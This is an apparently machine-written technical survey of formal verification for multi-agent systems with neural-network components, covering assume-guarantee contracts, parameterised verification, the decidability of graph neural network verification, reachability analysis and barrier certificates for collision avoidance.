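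The drawback is that the senders use only two thirds of the link's capacity, because their rates settle where x = 5 − x/2, which is 10/3 each. Capping the original senders at 5 would give the same guarantee, and they would settle at 5 each. But such a simple cap is rarely available, because the safe action for an aircraft or a drug pump depends on the situation.

Contracts also make it easier to replace a node. One contract can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much (*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026)). If we retrain the sender, we have to check that network again, but the rest of the proof still holds as long as the sender's output always stays between 0 and 4.5 for non-negative m.

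### Guarantees that depend on each other

The limit of 5 doesn't ensure that anyone uses the link, since two senders that always send at 0 would also satisfy it. A tighter contract assumes that the received rate is between 3 and 4, and guarantees that the sender's own rate is also in that range. The modified network satisfies this contract, because inputs from 3 to 4 give outputs from 3 to 3.5. If both senders' guarantees hold, the total rate is always between 6 and 8.

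However, each guarantee now depends on the other. As plain logic, the two contracts are "if y is in range, then x is" and "if x is in range, then y is". Both are true when x and y are both 9, which is out of range, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The contracts alone therefore don't prove that either rate is in range.

Induction over time removes the circularity. Suppose a rate leaves the range, and consider the first time this happens. The sender computed that rate from a message sent earlier, when every rate was still in range. Its contract therefore guarantees that the new rate is also in range, which is a contradiction. Since both senders start at 4, their rates always stay between 3 and 4.

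This argument doesn't work for liveness properties, because they have no first moment of violation. Suppose two language models each hold a file, and each model's specification requires it to release its file eventually if the other eventually does the same. Both specifications are met if neither model ever releases its file, so the system can deadlock. To rule this out, at least one specification has to require the release without that condition.

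### One network and its surroundings

Most contract proofs so far involve a single network, with conventional software or a physical process on the other side of the contract.

The 2018 proposal uses the example of a car that must stop within three seconds at a red light. One contract covers the brakes and the vehicle: if the image classifier reports red, the car stops in time. The other covers the classifier. To find this second contract, Păsăreanu and colleagues group training examples with the same label and use a verifier to check whether every input within some distance of a group's centre also gets that label. They give no proof for the car example, but they tested the grouping method on ACAS Xu, the aircraft controller, and verified 177 regions. In 125 of these the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives certain wrong ones. The contract guarantees nothing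 outside these regions, so the system needs a guard that detects inputs outside them and switches to a safe action.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the invariant check from the previous section. They place a condition called a bridge between the network and its environment:

- From any state in the invariant, the network's output satisfies the bridge.
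- From any state and output that satisfy the bridge, the environment's next state is in the invariant.

A neural-network verifier, AutoLIRPA, handles the first check, and a general logic solver, Z3, handles the second.

The bridge has to relate outputs to inputs. Suppose a counter should stay between 0 and 3, and at each step a network takes its value as input and outputs "add 1" or "reset". If the bridge only limits the output to these two values, it allows "add 1" at 3, which would take the counter to 4. A bridge that allows "add 1" only from 0 to 2, and "reset" only at 3, is enough to keep the counter in range.

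The tool finds the bridge automatically. It computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole invariant and checks the environment with those bounds. If the result is inconclusive, it cuts the invariant into smaller pieces and repeats the check on each. A person still has to supply the invariant. In the tests, a network steers a point through a two-dimensional maze, and the invariant is a rectangle that the point must never leave. These are the times in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

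| Network (layers × neurons) | One joint check | Divided at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 × 48 | 410.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 × 64 | no answer | 0.8 |
| 2 × 1,024 | no answer | 1.9 |

The joint check used Z3 alone, which isn't designed for neural networks, so part of the gain comes from giving each half of the check to a suitable tool. The method proved the invariant for 17 of 18 networks and disproved it for the other. Nine of the networks operated in a maze where the point's speed varied unpredictably. The proofs don't show that the point ever reaches its goal.

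The most rigorous version of the approach uses interactive theorem provers, programs that check every step of a proof that a person writes. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) divide the proof like this, where N is the network, ψ its contract and Φ the requirement for the system:

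ψ(N) ∧ ∀f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(the system with f as its controller)

The verifier Marabou proves that the neural network satisfies its contract. A person uses a theorem prover to prove that the system is correct for every function f that satisfies the contract, so this second proof does not have to be redone when the network is retrained.

Their first example is a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and outputs a change in velocity. Its contract assumes that both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, and guarantees an output within 1.25 of s − 2s′.

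When we substitute this output into the equations of motion, the old positions and velocities cancel. The car's next distance from the centre of the road depends only on the latest change in the wind (at most 1), the network's deviation (less than 1.25), one sensor error (at most 0.25) and another sensor error doubled (at most 0.5 after doubling). These add up to less than 3, so the car stays on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the contract's assumption holds again at the next step, and induction extends the result to runs of any length. The team completed this proof in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

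Their second example is a network that chooses drug doses from five measurements, including the drug's current concentration and the patient's age. The contract requires the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause to stay within a safe limit. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that if the network meets the contract, the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses are given. The proof assumes a simple model of the body and doses far enough apart for each to peak before the next. The team trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons against the contract to show that the contract can be met. A network that always chose a dose of zero would also meet it, so the proof is not evidence that the treatment works.

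In both examples, a person derived the contract. The proof also relies on the correctness of Marabou's answer and of Vehicle, the language that connects the two tools. Daggitt and colleagues expect that checkable proofs from verifiers could remove much of this reliance. Neither example has more than one learned node, but the method should extend to several. Marabou would check each network against its own contract, so no query would need to contain two networks, and the theorem would cover all combinations of functions that satisfy the contracts.

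### Contracts that guide training

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, a contract may be only a training target, with no proof that the agents meet it. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) starts from a human-supplied diagram of the events that complete a team's task, such as pressing a button to open a gate. The method automatically turns each event into a contract with a time limit and a required probability of success.

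The paper proves two results about the contracts: the separate pieces recombine into exactly the original task, and if every agent meets its contracts, the team meets the combined contract. The proofs don't cover the agents' learned behaviour. The success rates come from test runs and are, in the paper's words, "not certified lower bounds". The agents also learn tables of values rather than neural networks.

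In one test, a chess king, knight and rook must press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The king almost always failed to press the first yellow plate, so the method chose another route and reassigned some jobs. The six steps of the final plan had estimated success rates of 98% to 100%. If these were proved lower bounds, their product would guarantee the team a success rate of about 96%. On three other benchmarks, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation run. In timing tests, comparable methods took 7 to 11 times as long to train.

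That is good evidence that contracts help with training. But the method runs only one subtask at a time and assumes that idle agents don't interfere, so the two senders' original problem, in which both act at once on old information, cannot arise.

### What separate guarantees lose

Contracts that give each node its own range can be too loose to prove that a safe system is safe. With a lock and fresh messages, the combined rate of the two original senders never exceeds 10. But each sender's rate can be 4 or 6, so each needs a range of 4 to 6, and two separate ranges allow a total of 12.

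A contract that relates the two rates solves this. The network guarantees that its new rate plus m is exactly 10. The lock and the message system guarantee that m is the other sender's current rate and that this rate doesn't change during the update. Together, these guarantees imply that the total is 10 after every update. The network's guarantee is still the same single-network property, but the proof now also depends on the software that connects the nodes.

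Another solution is to let one node rely on a promise by the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each agent's action must be safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. That rules out (1,0), which may be the best joint action. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can choose 1. Similarly, if one sender promises to stay at or below 4, the other can use up to 6, and together they can fill the link.

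Their method searches for such promises automatically. It lists combinations of short temporal formulas, one per agent, and selects those that imply the team's safety requirement and that all the agents can satisfy at once. To check the second condition, it starts with every state of a finite model and repeatedly removes those where no set of permitted actions keeps the team within the remaining states. If the starting state remains when there is nothing more to remove, the agents can keep their promises, even if the promises depend on each other. During training, the method switches between the approved combinations to find the one that earns the most reward.

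These contracts are proved, unlike those of Klukas and Neary, but without verifying the networks. A filter on each agent blocks every action its contract forbids, so safety doesn't depend on what the network has learned. In three of the six benchmarks, no set of independent filters could satisfy the chosen safety requirement. In one of these, a runner must pass through doors that two other agents hold open, which is safe only if those agents are guaranteed to stay. Where independent filters could satisfy the requirement, agents with contracts received more reward than agents with independent filters and approached the results of a centrally controlled team.

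The check that approves the contracts here uses a model of all the agents at once, so the nodes are not fully separate and the check can still suffer from state-space explosion. When the system runs, each agent needs only its own filter, provided it can work out from its own observations which actions are allowed.

If all the other contracts are known, a program can sometimes compute the missing one. For example, if the total must stay within 10 and one sender guarantees at most 6, the other must guarantee at most 4. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) automates this for a fragment of temporal logic. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) gives rules for combining the contracts of several components, with an invariant for each, into a safety proof for the whole system. A computed contract only specifies what a node must do, so someone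 still has to train a network to satisfy it and prove that it does.

### Contracts for cameras

Contracts are hardest to write for networks that interpret images, such as those that recognise pedestrians, because nobody can define the correct output for every image. One approach is to derive the contract from the rest of the system, which has a precise model.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the assumption a network must satisfy to keep an aircraft safe as it steers along a taxiway using a camera. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The method leaves the network out, lets the estimates take any value, and works backwards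 from the unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates avoid them. The resulting assumption is the weakest one that guarantees safety, so the aircraft stays safe if and only if the network satisfies it.

This contract allows harmless mistakes. In the coarsest version, position and heading each have three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is right of the centre line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left. The contract is also small. With 101 position ranges, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709 in the model of the controller and aircraft, and took 82 seconds to compute.

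Even so, the researchers consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the contract, because the proof would need a model of the camera and everything it might capture. They instead propose a monitor that checks the network's estimates during operation. When the monitor detects a violation, the aircraft needs another safe action, such as stopping. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, they calculate that the probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so the monitor would eventually have to intervene.

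A second reply is to learn the contract from data. A perception contract gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that the network might produce. It must meet two conditions, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) calls conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the network's estimate is always in the set, and correctness means that every estimate in the set leads to a safe next state. Earlier studies proved correctness but only tested conformance, so their safety proofs assume conformance, which could fail in a new kind of weather. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) adjusts the contract to fit both the data and the safety requirement. In case studies of an aircraft landing and a drone flying through gates, this refinement also helped identify dangerous conditions, such as a low sun.

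Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse while a car is driving. Their system works out which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were true. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where the original system became unsafe, this kept the car safe in 33, and the corrected journeys took 2.8% longer on average. They think the 12 failures may have occurred because the learned contract, which nobody had proved to cover the network's actual errors, did not cover them.

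A third reply is to attach a probability to the contract. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines it as the probability that a run satisfies "if A, then G". This probability can mislead because a run where A fails counts as a success. If a camera's contract assumes clear weather and the weather is clear in only 10% of runs, the contract holds in at least 90% of runs however bad the camera is.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a contract for learned perception documents what engineers expect but doesn't guarantee it by itself. It recommends stating the assumed sensor quality, weather and response time, and having the component report "unknown" when an assumption fails. It would also let language models propose contracts, as long as something else checks them. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents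 Using Contracts* (2026) gives contracts a similar role for language models themselves, checking an agent's actions against its contract while it runs.

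## Can one proof cover any number of nodes?

One proof can cover any number of nodes if the nodes are identical and affect each other only in limited ways. A guarantee proved only for a fixed number of nodes can fail when one more is added.

The modified senders from the previous section each set their rate to ReLU(5 − m/2), where m is now the sum of all the other senders' rates. They start at 0 and update together. With two senders, each receives 0 and moves to 5, so the total is 10, which the link can carry. With three, each also moves to 5, and the total is 15. Each then receives 10 and drops back to 0, so the total alternates between 0 and 15. Every sender still meets its contract by keeping its rate between 0 and 5, but for n senders that contract only limits the total to 5n.

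If the senders update one at a time and messages are fresh, the total never exceeds 10. Suppose it is at most 10 before an update. Then m, the other senders' total, is also at most 10, and the new total is m + (5 − m/2) = 5 + m/2, which is at most 10. This invariant doesn't depend on the number of senders, so one check covers any number of them.

Parameterised verification automatically looks for proofs that cover any number of nodes. It tries to determine whether a system of n copies of one node template satisfies its specification for every n. Each size is decidable for a fixed number of steps, but checking sizes one at a time would never finish because there are infinitely many. In general, no algorithm can decide whether the specification holds for every n, even if each node has only a few states, because a row of n nodes can store n symbols and, with no limit on n, can simulate a Turing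 machine's unbounded tape. Researchers therefore restrict how nodes interact so that checking a finite number of smaller or abstract systems is enough to settle the answer.

### A template that contains a neural network

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended this approach to nodes with neural networks. In the paper's template, a network handles perception and an ordinary program handles action. The network takes the agent's private state, its previous percept and the state of the environment, and outputs a new percept. A programmed rule lists the actions that this percept allows, and the agent may take any of them. All agents act at once. Each agent's next private state depends on its own action, the environment's action, and the set of actions that all the agents performed.

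The main restriction is the word "set", because a set records which actions occurred but not how many agents performed each one. The model therefore does not cover the three senders, because each reacts to a sum.

The paper's example is a colony that needs a guard. Each agent has a health between 0 and 4, starts at 3, and dies at 0. Guarding lowers an agent's health by 2. Resting raises it by 1 if another agent is guarding and lowers it by 3 if none is. The network determines from an agent's health whether the agent volunteers, and a volunteer may guard or rest.

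The specifications use the bounded version of CTL from the section on joint verification, with "for all agents" added:

∀v₁,v₂: EXᵏ(alive(v₁) ∧ alive(v₂))

This means that any two agents can both be alive after k steps. With AX instead of EX, both must be alive in every future. A formula may use EX or AX but not both.

### Replacing the crowd with one agent

The method keeps m agents as they are, where m is the number of agents the formula mentions. Since all agents are identical and start in the same state, it doesn't matter which m these are. A single "zero-one agent" replaces all the others. Its state is the set of states that the replaced agents are in. In the colony, {1, 4} means that some of them have health 1 and the rest have health 4. There are only 31 possible sets of health values, however many agents are replaced. At the start the set is {3}. If some of these agents guard and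 the others rest, it becomes {1, 4}.

Kouvaros and colleagues prove three results about this abstract system. All of them concern what can happen to the m agents that the method keeps:

- The abstract system can do everything that any real system with more than m agents can do.
- For any fixed number of steps, a large enough real system can do everything that the abstract system can do. In the colony, a group of agents in the same state can split in two at each step, so m + 2ᵇ agents are always enough for b steps.
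- A real system can do everything that a smaller one can do, because an extra agent can copy an existing one without changing the set of actions.

The senders fail the third condition because a third sender that copies another adds its own 5 to the total, and the others react to the increase.

For a property of every future, it is enough to check the abstract system and the real system with exactly m agents. If both pass, the property holds for any system with m or more agents. If the abstract system fails, so does every sufficiently large real one. For a property of some future, the method finds the smallest real system that can match the abstract one for the required number of steps, then checks every system from m agents up to that size. This also shows whether there is a number of agents at which the property starts to hold, which the paper calls an emergence threshold.

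### What the colony experiments proved

The researchers trained one network, with two hidden layers of four neurons, in games with four agents. They then asked whether two agents can both be alive after k steps, with a time limit of one hour per check:

| Agents in the colony | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes, 0.09 s | no, 1.5 s | no, 5.5 s | no, 61 s |
| 3 | yes, 0.13 s | yes, 0.3 s | yes, 0.5 s | yes, 133 s |
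| 4 | yes, 0.5 s | yes, 1.2 s | yes, 2.3 s | yes, 4.3 s |
| 5 | yes, 1.2 s | yes, 3.4 s | yes, 18 s | yes, 96 s |
| 6 | yes, 5.1 s | yes, 18 s | no answer | no answer |

The proof requires only the first two rows. For k = 5, the checks in those rows take just over three minutes and cover colonies of every size, while a direct check of six agents timed out.

The result is easy to check by hand. Two agents can go from health (3,3) to (1,4) and then (2,2), where a guard would die, and without a guard both would die. Three agents can go through (3,3,3), (1,4,4), (2,2,4), (3,3,2), (1,4,3) and back to (2,2,4). If the network volunteers whenever health is 3 or 4, the three agents could repeat the cycle from (2,2,4) forever, though no formula in the bounded logic can express that.

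The stronger property, survival in every future, is false for colonies of any size. If every volunteer rests on the first step, everyone's health drops from 3 to 0. Since the dead don't recover, the property also fails at every later step, including two values of k for which the solver ran out of time. So three agents are enough to make survival possible, but nothing in the system makes them choose the actions needed.

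The theorem is more impressive than the experiments. The network's only input is a health value with five possibilities, so a five-row table could replace the network. The experiments therefore give little idea of how well the method would work on a realistic network. The model also requires every agent to act at every step, with no late messages. The researchers leave systems in which agents act at different times for future work.

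### Graph neural networks over all graphs

A graph neural network (GNN) allows richer interaction because its nodes can react to sums of their neighbours' values. It applies the same small network at every vertex of a graph. Each vertex starts with a list of numbers, called its label. In each layer, the network takes a vertex's current values and the sum of its neighbours' current values, and outputs the vertex's new values. If each vertex is a separate machine, a layer is one round of messages in which all the machines update together.

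One update of the senders is a single GNN layer on a graph that links every pair of vertices. When all labels are 0, a graph of two vertices gives a total of 10 and a triangle gives 15. To verify the system for any number of senders, we have to check whether any graph leads to a bad output.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every GNN that computes one output from the sum over all vertices, if the graphs can be of any size and the labels are expressive enough. Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem. A player has a few kinds of tile, each with one word on top and another below, and must lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same text. Each kind can be used as often as needed. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order 1, 3, 1, 2 works,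 because both rows spell aabbaaabb. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

A graph can represent a solution as two chains of vertices, one for each row, with one vertex per letter. Links between the chains mark where tiles begin, and extra vertices help to compare the rows. The GNN computes an error at each vertex, which is zero only if the letters and tiles around it fit together, and then adds up the errors. Some graph gives a total error of zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could verify every such GNN would also solve every such puzzle.

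### Limiting the number of neighbours

The problem becomes decidable if the output belongs to a single vertex and no vertex has more than d neighbours. In a GNN with k layers, information travels at most k links, so vertices farther away cannot affect the output. Sälzer and Lange show that it is enough to check trees of depth k, which have finitely many shapes. For each shape, the computation is an ordinary ReLU network that takes the labels as inputs, so a standard verifier can check it.

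One proof can cover graphs of any size. Suppose each radio transmitter in a network interferes with at most two others, and its rate plus its neighbours' rates must not exceed 10. If every transmitter sets its rate to ReLU(3 − m/2), where m is the sum of its neighbours' rates, then no rate exceeds 3 and no local total exceeds 9. These bounds hold for any number of transmitters.

Limiting the number of neighbours does not help when all the senders share one link, because each sender receives messages from all the others, so a limit of d neighbours also limits the link to d + 1 senders. Sälzer and Lange also point out that verification becomes impossible again if the specification can require one vertex to be linked to all the others. A central server that communicates with every node is such a vertex.

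With at most three neighbours per vertex, the largest tree has 10 vertices for two layers and 3,070 for ten. Sälzer (2026) proved in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete even with this limit of three, and therefore provably harder than verifying an ordinary ReLU network. The difficulty comes from allowing labels with unlimited digits, because one label can then store a whole snapshot of a computer's memory. In the proof, each vertex of a binary tree stores the first and last snapshots of a stretch of computation, and its two children do the same for the two halves of that stretch. This lets a GNN with few layers check an exponentially long computation. The idea for the proof came from the language model GPT-6 Astra.

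### How the arithmetic changes the answer

Limiting the values that a vertex can take also helps. Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, studied GNNs whose labels come from a finite set, with no limit on the number of neighbours. If messages travel both ways along each link, the problem is undecidable with ordinary ReLU. It becomes decidable with truncated ReLU, which also caps values at 1, because each layer then has finitely many possible values. For instance, a vertex that adds a third for every red neighbour can only have the value 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, even if it has a thousand red neighbours.

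Real computers work with fixed precision, which has a similar effect. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) showed that with fixed precision, verification is decidable even if every vertex also receives a sum over the whole graph. The table compares these results. In every row, the question is whether some graph, however large, leads to a given output at one vertex.

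| What a vertex receives | Arithmetic | Restriction | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' sum | Exact, ReLU | At most d neighbours | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer |
| Neighbours' sum | Exact, ReLU | Finite set of labels | Undecidable | Benedikt and colleagues |
| Neighbours' sum | Exact, truncated ReLU | Finite set of labels | PSPACE-complete | Benedikt and colleagues |
| Neighbours' and global sums | Exact, truncated ReLU | Finite set of labels | Undecidable | Benedikt and colleagues |
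| Neighbours' sum | Fixed precision | None | PSPACE-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |
| Neighbours' and global sums | Fixed precision | None | NEXPTIME-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |

The undecidable cases depend on exact arithmetic, which no deployed GNN has. With fixed precision and a global sum, the problem is decidable but NEXPTIME-complete, so it can be impractical to solve even for small inputs. Limiting the number of vertices as well makes it NP-complete, but the proof then covers only systems within that limit.

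### Proofs for one known graph

Practical tools mostly avoid these limits by fixing the graph and letting only the numbers on it vary. Tumlin and colleagues do this for GNNs that predict voltages in a power grid, where the vertices are connection points called buses and the edges are power lines. Their tool, NNV3, computes the effect of each linear step exactly, including the sums over neighbours, and over-approximates ReLU. They ran it on 10 graph instances of a standard 24-bus test grid for each of three GNN designs. They let the power values vary by 0.00001 to 0.01 and checked whether the predicted voltages stayed within safe limits. They describe this as a feasibility demonstration, not a study of scale.

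NNV's documentation, *Graph Neural Network Reachability*, gives a larger case with 118 buses. The GNN has three layers, so the prediction for a bus depends only on buses within three links, typically 15 to 35. Each bus has 160 ReLU units, so a prediction depends on 2,400 to 5,600 units instead of the whole grid's 18,880. Verification takes less than 90 seconds with variations of 0.01.

These proofs cover the GNN's predictions, not the grid itself, so a GNN that always predicted a normal voltage would pass verification. One program does the whole calculation, so the buses are not learned nodes. The same method would apply if each bus ran its own copy of the network and all the buses updated together.

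A proof for one fixed graph no longer applies if a link fails. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents a method that covers every graph obtainable by adding or deleting a limited number of edges. With 24 vertices there are 276 possible edges, so even a limit of two changes gives 38,227 graphs. The method is sound and complete, but the number of vertices stays fixed.

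### Which systems have identical nodes?

A drone swarm or a group of warehouse robots comes closest to fitting the colony model, if every machine runs the same version of the same controller. The machines can differ in battery charge or sensor error, as long as the template allows for all of these differences. However, machines that avoid each other must react to positions, and the colony model cannot represent the positions of an unlimited number of neighbours. GNN controllers can take these positions as input, and the next section covers safety certificates for such controllers.

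Wireless devices that listen before they transmit fit the colony model better, because a device may detect only that a channel is busy, not how many others are using it. The model can express the requirement that no two devices transmit at once, but it can't represent a channel that delivers a message only if exactly one device transmits, because that depends on a count.

Internet senders don't fit a single template well because they run different congestion controllers. Even separately trained copies of one controller can behave differently, as Aurora's did. A gradual software update also leaves a fleet running two versions for a while. If all the versions are known, the template can include them and let each node choose one in an extra first step. Because the choice is nondeterministic, a proof about every possible execution then covers every mix of versions.

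Teams of language models often consist of copies of one model, but each copy has its own instructions and conversation history. The same technique could cover a short list of roles, but the template would still be too large to verify because it would contain the whole language model.

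## How are collisions ruled out between machines with learned controllers?

There are two main ways to prove that drones, vehicles or robots with learned controllers will not collide. Reachability analysis computes every position that the machines can reach and checks that none involves a collision. A barrier certificate is a function of the machines' positions and speeds that is negative in every collision, starts at zero or above, and can never drop below zero as the machines move. Researchers have trained certificates for groups of over a thousand machines. But a trained certificate is not a proof until a verifier has checked it in every state, and such direct checks appear to have covered at most six vehicles.

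### Computing forwards from the start

The forward method computes bounds on the machines' states one step at a time, as in Hosseini and colleagues' bound propagation. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) developed an early version for several machines in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. Their main example is a platoon, a line of vehicles that each try to keep a fixed distance from the one in front.

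The obvious approach treats the platoon as one big machine, whose state lists the spacing, speed and acceleration of every vehicle. Gates and colleagues instead solve a separate problem for each vehicle, because its next state depends only on its own state and that of the vehicle in front. One step works like this:

1. Take a box of possible states for the vehicle and another for the vehicle in front.
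2. Add two ReLU layers to the vehicle's network, which cap its output at the limits of the engine and brakes.
3. Write the boxes and the ReLUs as quadratic inequalities. Then use semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, to find an upper and a lower limit for each number in the vehicle's next state.
4. Do the same for every other vehicle, and use the new boxes to start the next step.

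The two approaches gave the same bounds, but their running times were very different:

| Vehicles | One problem per vehicle | One joint problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 7.0 s | 75 s |
| 3 | 11.6 s | 563 s |
| 4 | 14.2 s | 3,637 s |
| 5 | 20.8 s | 41,025 s (over 11 hours) |

The largest test had nine vehicles, each with a network of two hidden layers of 15 neurons. It covered five steps of 0.1 seconds while the platoon's target speed dropped by a tenth. Half a second is far too short to show that a platoon is safe, and the test computed the range of each spacing but did not compare it with a collision distance.

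The method can allow for an imperfect model of the vehicles. In one test, Gates and colleagues allowed the numbers describing each vehicle's motion to be off by up to 1% in either direction. They solved the programs for the extreme cases, which also covers all the values in between. The sets grew because a 1% error in a speed of 20 adds 0.2 at every step. The method does not cover late or noisy measurements, because each controller receives the exact current speed of the vehicle in front.

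### Computing backwards from a collision

Forward sets work badly for machines that dodge each other. Suppose a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or right. The usual methods enclose all its possible positions in one convex shape, which has no dents or holes. Because this shape contains both routes, it also contains the obstacle between them, so the method reports a possible collision even if none can happen.

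Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett demonstrated this problem in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, and proposed working backwards from the collision instead. Their method, ReBAR, handles two machines at a time and uses only their relative position. A collision can happen anywhere on the map, but the relative positions that count as a collision are always the same. The steps are:

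1. Define the collision set. For machines of radius 0.5, it contains every relative position with both coordinates between −1 and 1.
2. Pick a direction, such as "right". Solve a MILP that contains both networks, to find the relative position furthest to the right from which the next move ends in the collision set.
3. Repeat this for other directions. Together the limits form a polygon, which contains every relative position that leads to a collision.
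4. Check whether the polygon lies inside the collision set. If it does, only machines that already overlap can overlap after the next step, so machines that start apart stay apart forever.

To allow for sensing errors, the MILP lets each network receive any position within a fixed distance of the true one. In the tests this distance was 0.5, equal to the radius of a machine.

ReBAR proved that a moving machine never hits a stationary one. It could not prove safety for two machines trained to imitate reciprocal velocity obstacles, a well-known avoidance rule. Although the networks matched the rule closely on test data, the polygon extended outside the collision set on the side where the machines' routes to their goals conflict. The computation took 11 seconds.

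A polygon like this is still useful while the machines are moving. In about 1.4 milliseconds, a small linear program checks whether their estimated positions could lie inside it. If they could not, the next step will be collision-free.

For larger groups, ReBAR checks each pair separately and assumes the other machines could be anywhere. Ten machines make 45 pairs. Each pair took up to 322 seconds, so checking them all would take up to about four hours on one computer, or a few minutes with enough computers in parallel. But the researchers had not trained these ten machines to avoid each other, so the test measured speed and did not prove the group safe. The largest group that ReBAR proved safe in the paper has two machines, one of which never moves.

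### A function that cannot drop below zero

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, use the standard three conditions for a barrier certificate h:

- h ≥ 0 in every starting state.
- h < 0 in every dangerous state.
- Wherever h ≥ 0, dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes as the machines move, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h/2. The third condition limits how fast h can fall. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero h cannot fall at all. The states with h ≥ 0 therefore form an invariant. This invariant gives a guarantee with no time limit, unlike a forward reachable set.

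In one example, a car must stay at least 5 metres behind the car in front, which drives at a constant speed. The follower can brake at up to 5 m/s². The gap is d metres, and the closing speed w is the follower's speed minus the leader's.

The simplest candidate is h = d − 5, but it fails. If the gap is 6 metres and the cars are closing at 10 m/s, h is 1, yet no amount of braking can keep it above zero. A valid certificate has to subtract the braking distance as well:

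h = d − 5 − w²/10

(If w is negative, the gap is growing and the last term drops out.) When the follower accelerates at a, h changes at a rate of −w − wa/5. With α(h) = h/2 and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the third condition becomes a ≤ h/4 − 5:

| Gap | h | What the follower must do |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 20 | not accelerate |
| 20 m | 5 | brake at 3.75 m/s² or more |
| 15 m | 0 | brake at the full 5 m/s² |
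| 12 m | −3 | too late, the gap will shrink below 5 m |

The follower can always meet the condition, since full braking keeps h constant at any closing speed. If its controller is a neural network, a verifier still has to prove that the network brakes hard enough in every state with h ≥ 0.

The certificate depends on how the car in front brakes. If that car also brakes at 5 m/s², the follower's braking no longer reduces the closing speed, and at a closing speed of 10 m/s, h falls by 10 every second. So if both cars have learned controllers, the proof needs either a certificate that includes both speeds or a contract that limits how hard the leader brakes.

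A late measurement also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the cars have been closing at 10 m/s and the follower's reading is half a second old. The reading is 20 metres, so the follower brakes at 3.75 m/s², but the real gap is already 15 metres, which requires full braking. If the designer knows the maximum delay, the controller can subtract from the reading the distance the cars may close in that time, which is 5 metres here. A known limit on sensor error can be handled the same way.

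### Certificates trained on samples

Writing h by hand is hard when machines have complicated dynamics, weak motors and many neighbours. Researchers therefore train one network to compute h and another to control the machine. The training program samples states, measures how much h violates the three conditions at each one, and adjusts both networks to reduce these violations.

Qin and colleagues did this for groups. Each machine i has its own certificate hᵢ, which depends on its own state and on the neighbours it can observe. If the three conditions hold for every machine, the whole group is safe. For example, a collision between machines 3 and 7 would make h₃ negative, but h₃ starts at zero or above and can never become negative. The machines need no central controller to coordinate them. However, how fast h₃ changes depends partly on how machine 3's neighbours move, so each machine's guarantee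 relies on the others' controllers.

They trained the networks with 8 machines and copied them to as many as 1,024 simulated drones. In a maze, each drone kept a safe distance 99.56% of the time on average, so with 1,024 drones, about four or five were too close to something at any given moment.

This result includes a correction during flight. When the controller chose an action that violated the third condition, a program adjusted the action until the condition held or the program ran out of attempts. The program made these adjustments in about one step in six. Without the correction, the safety rate fell to 97.41%.

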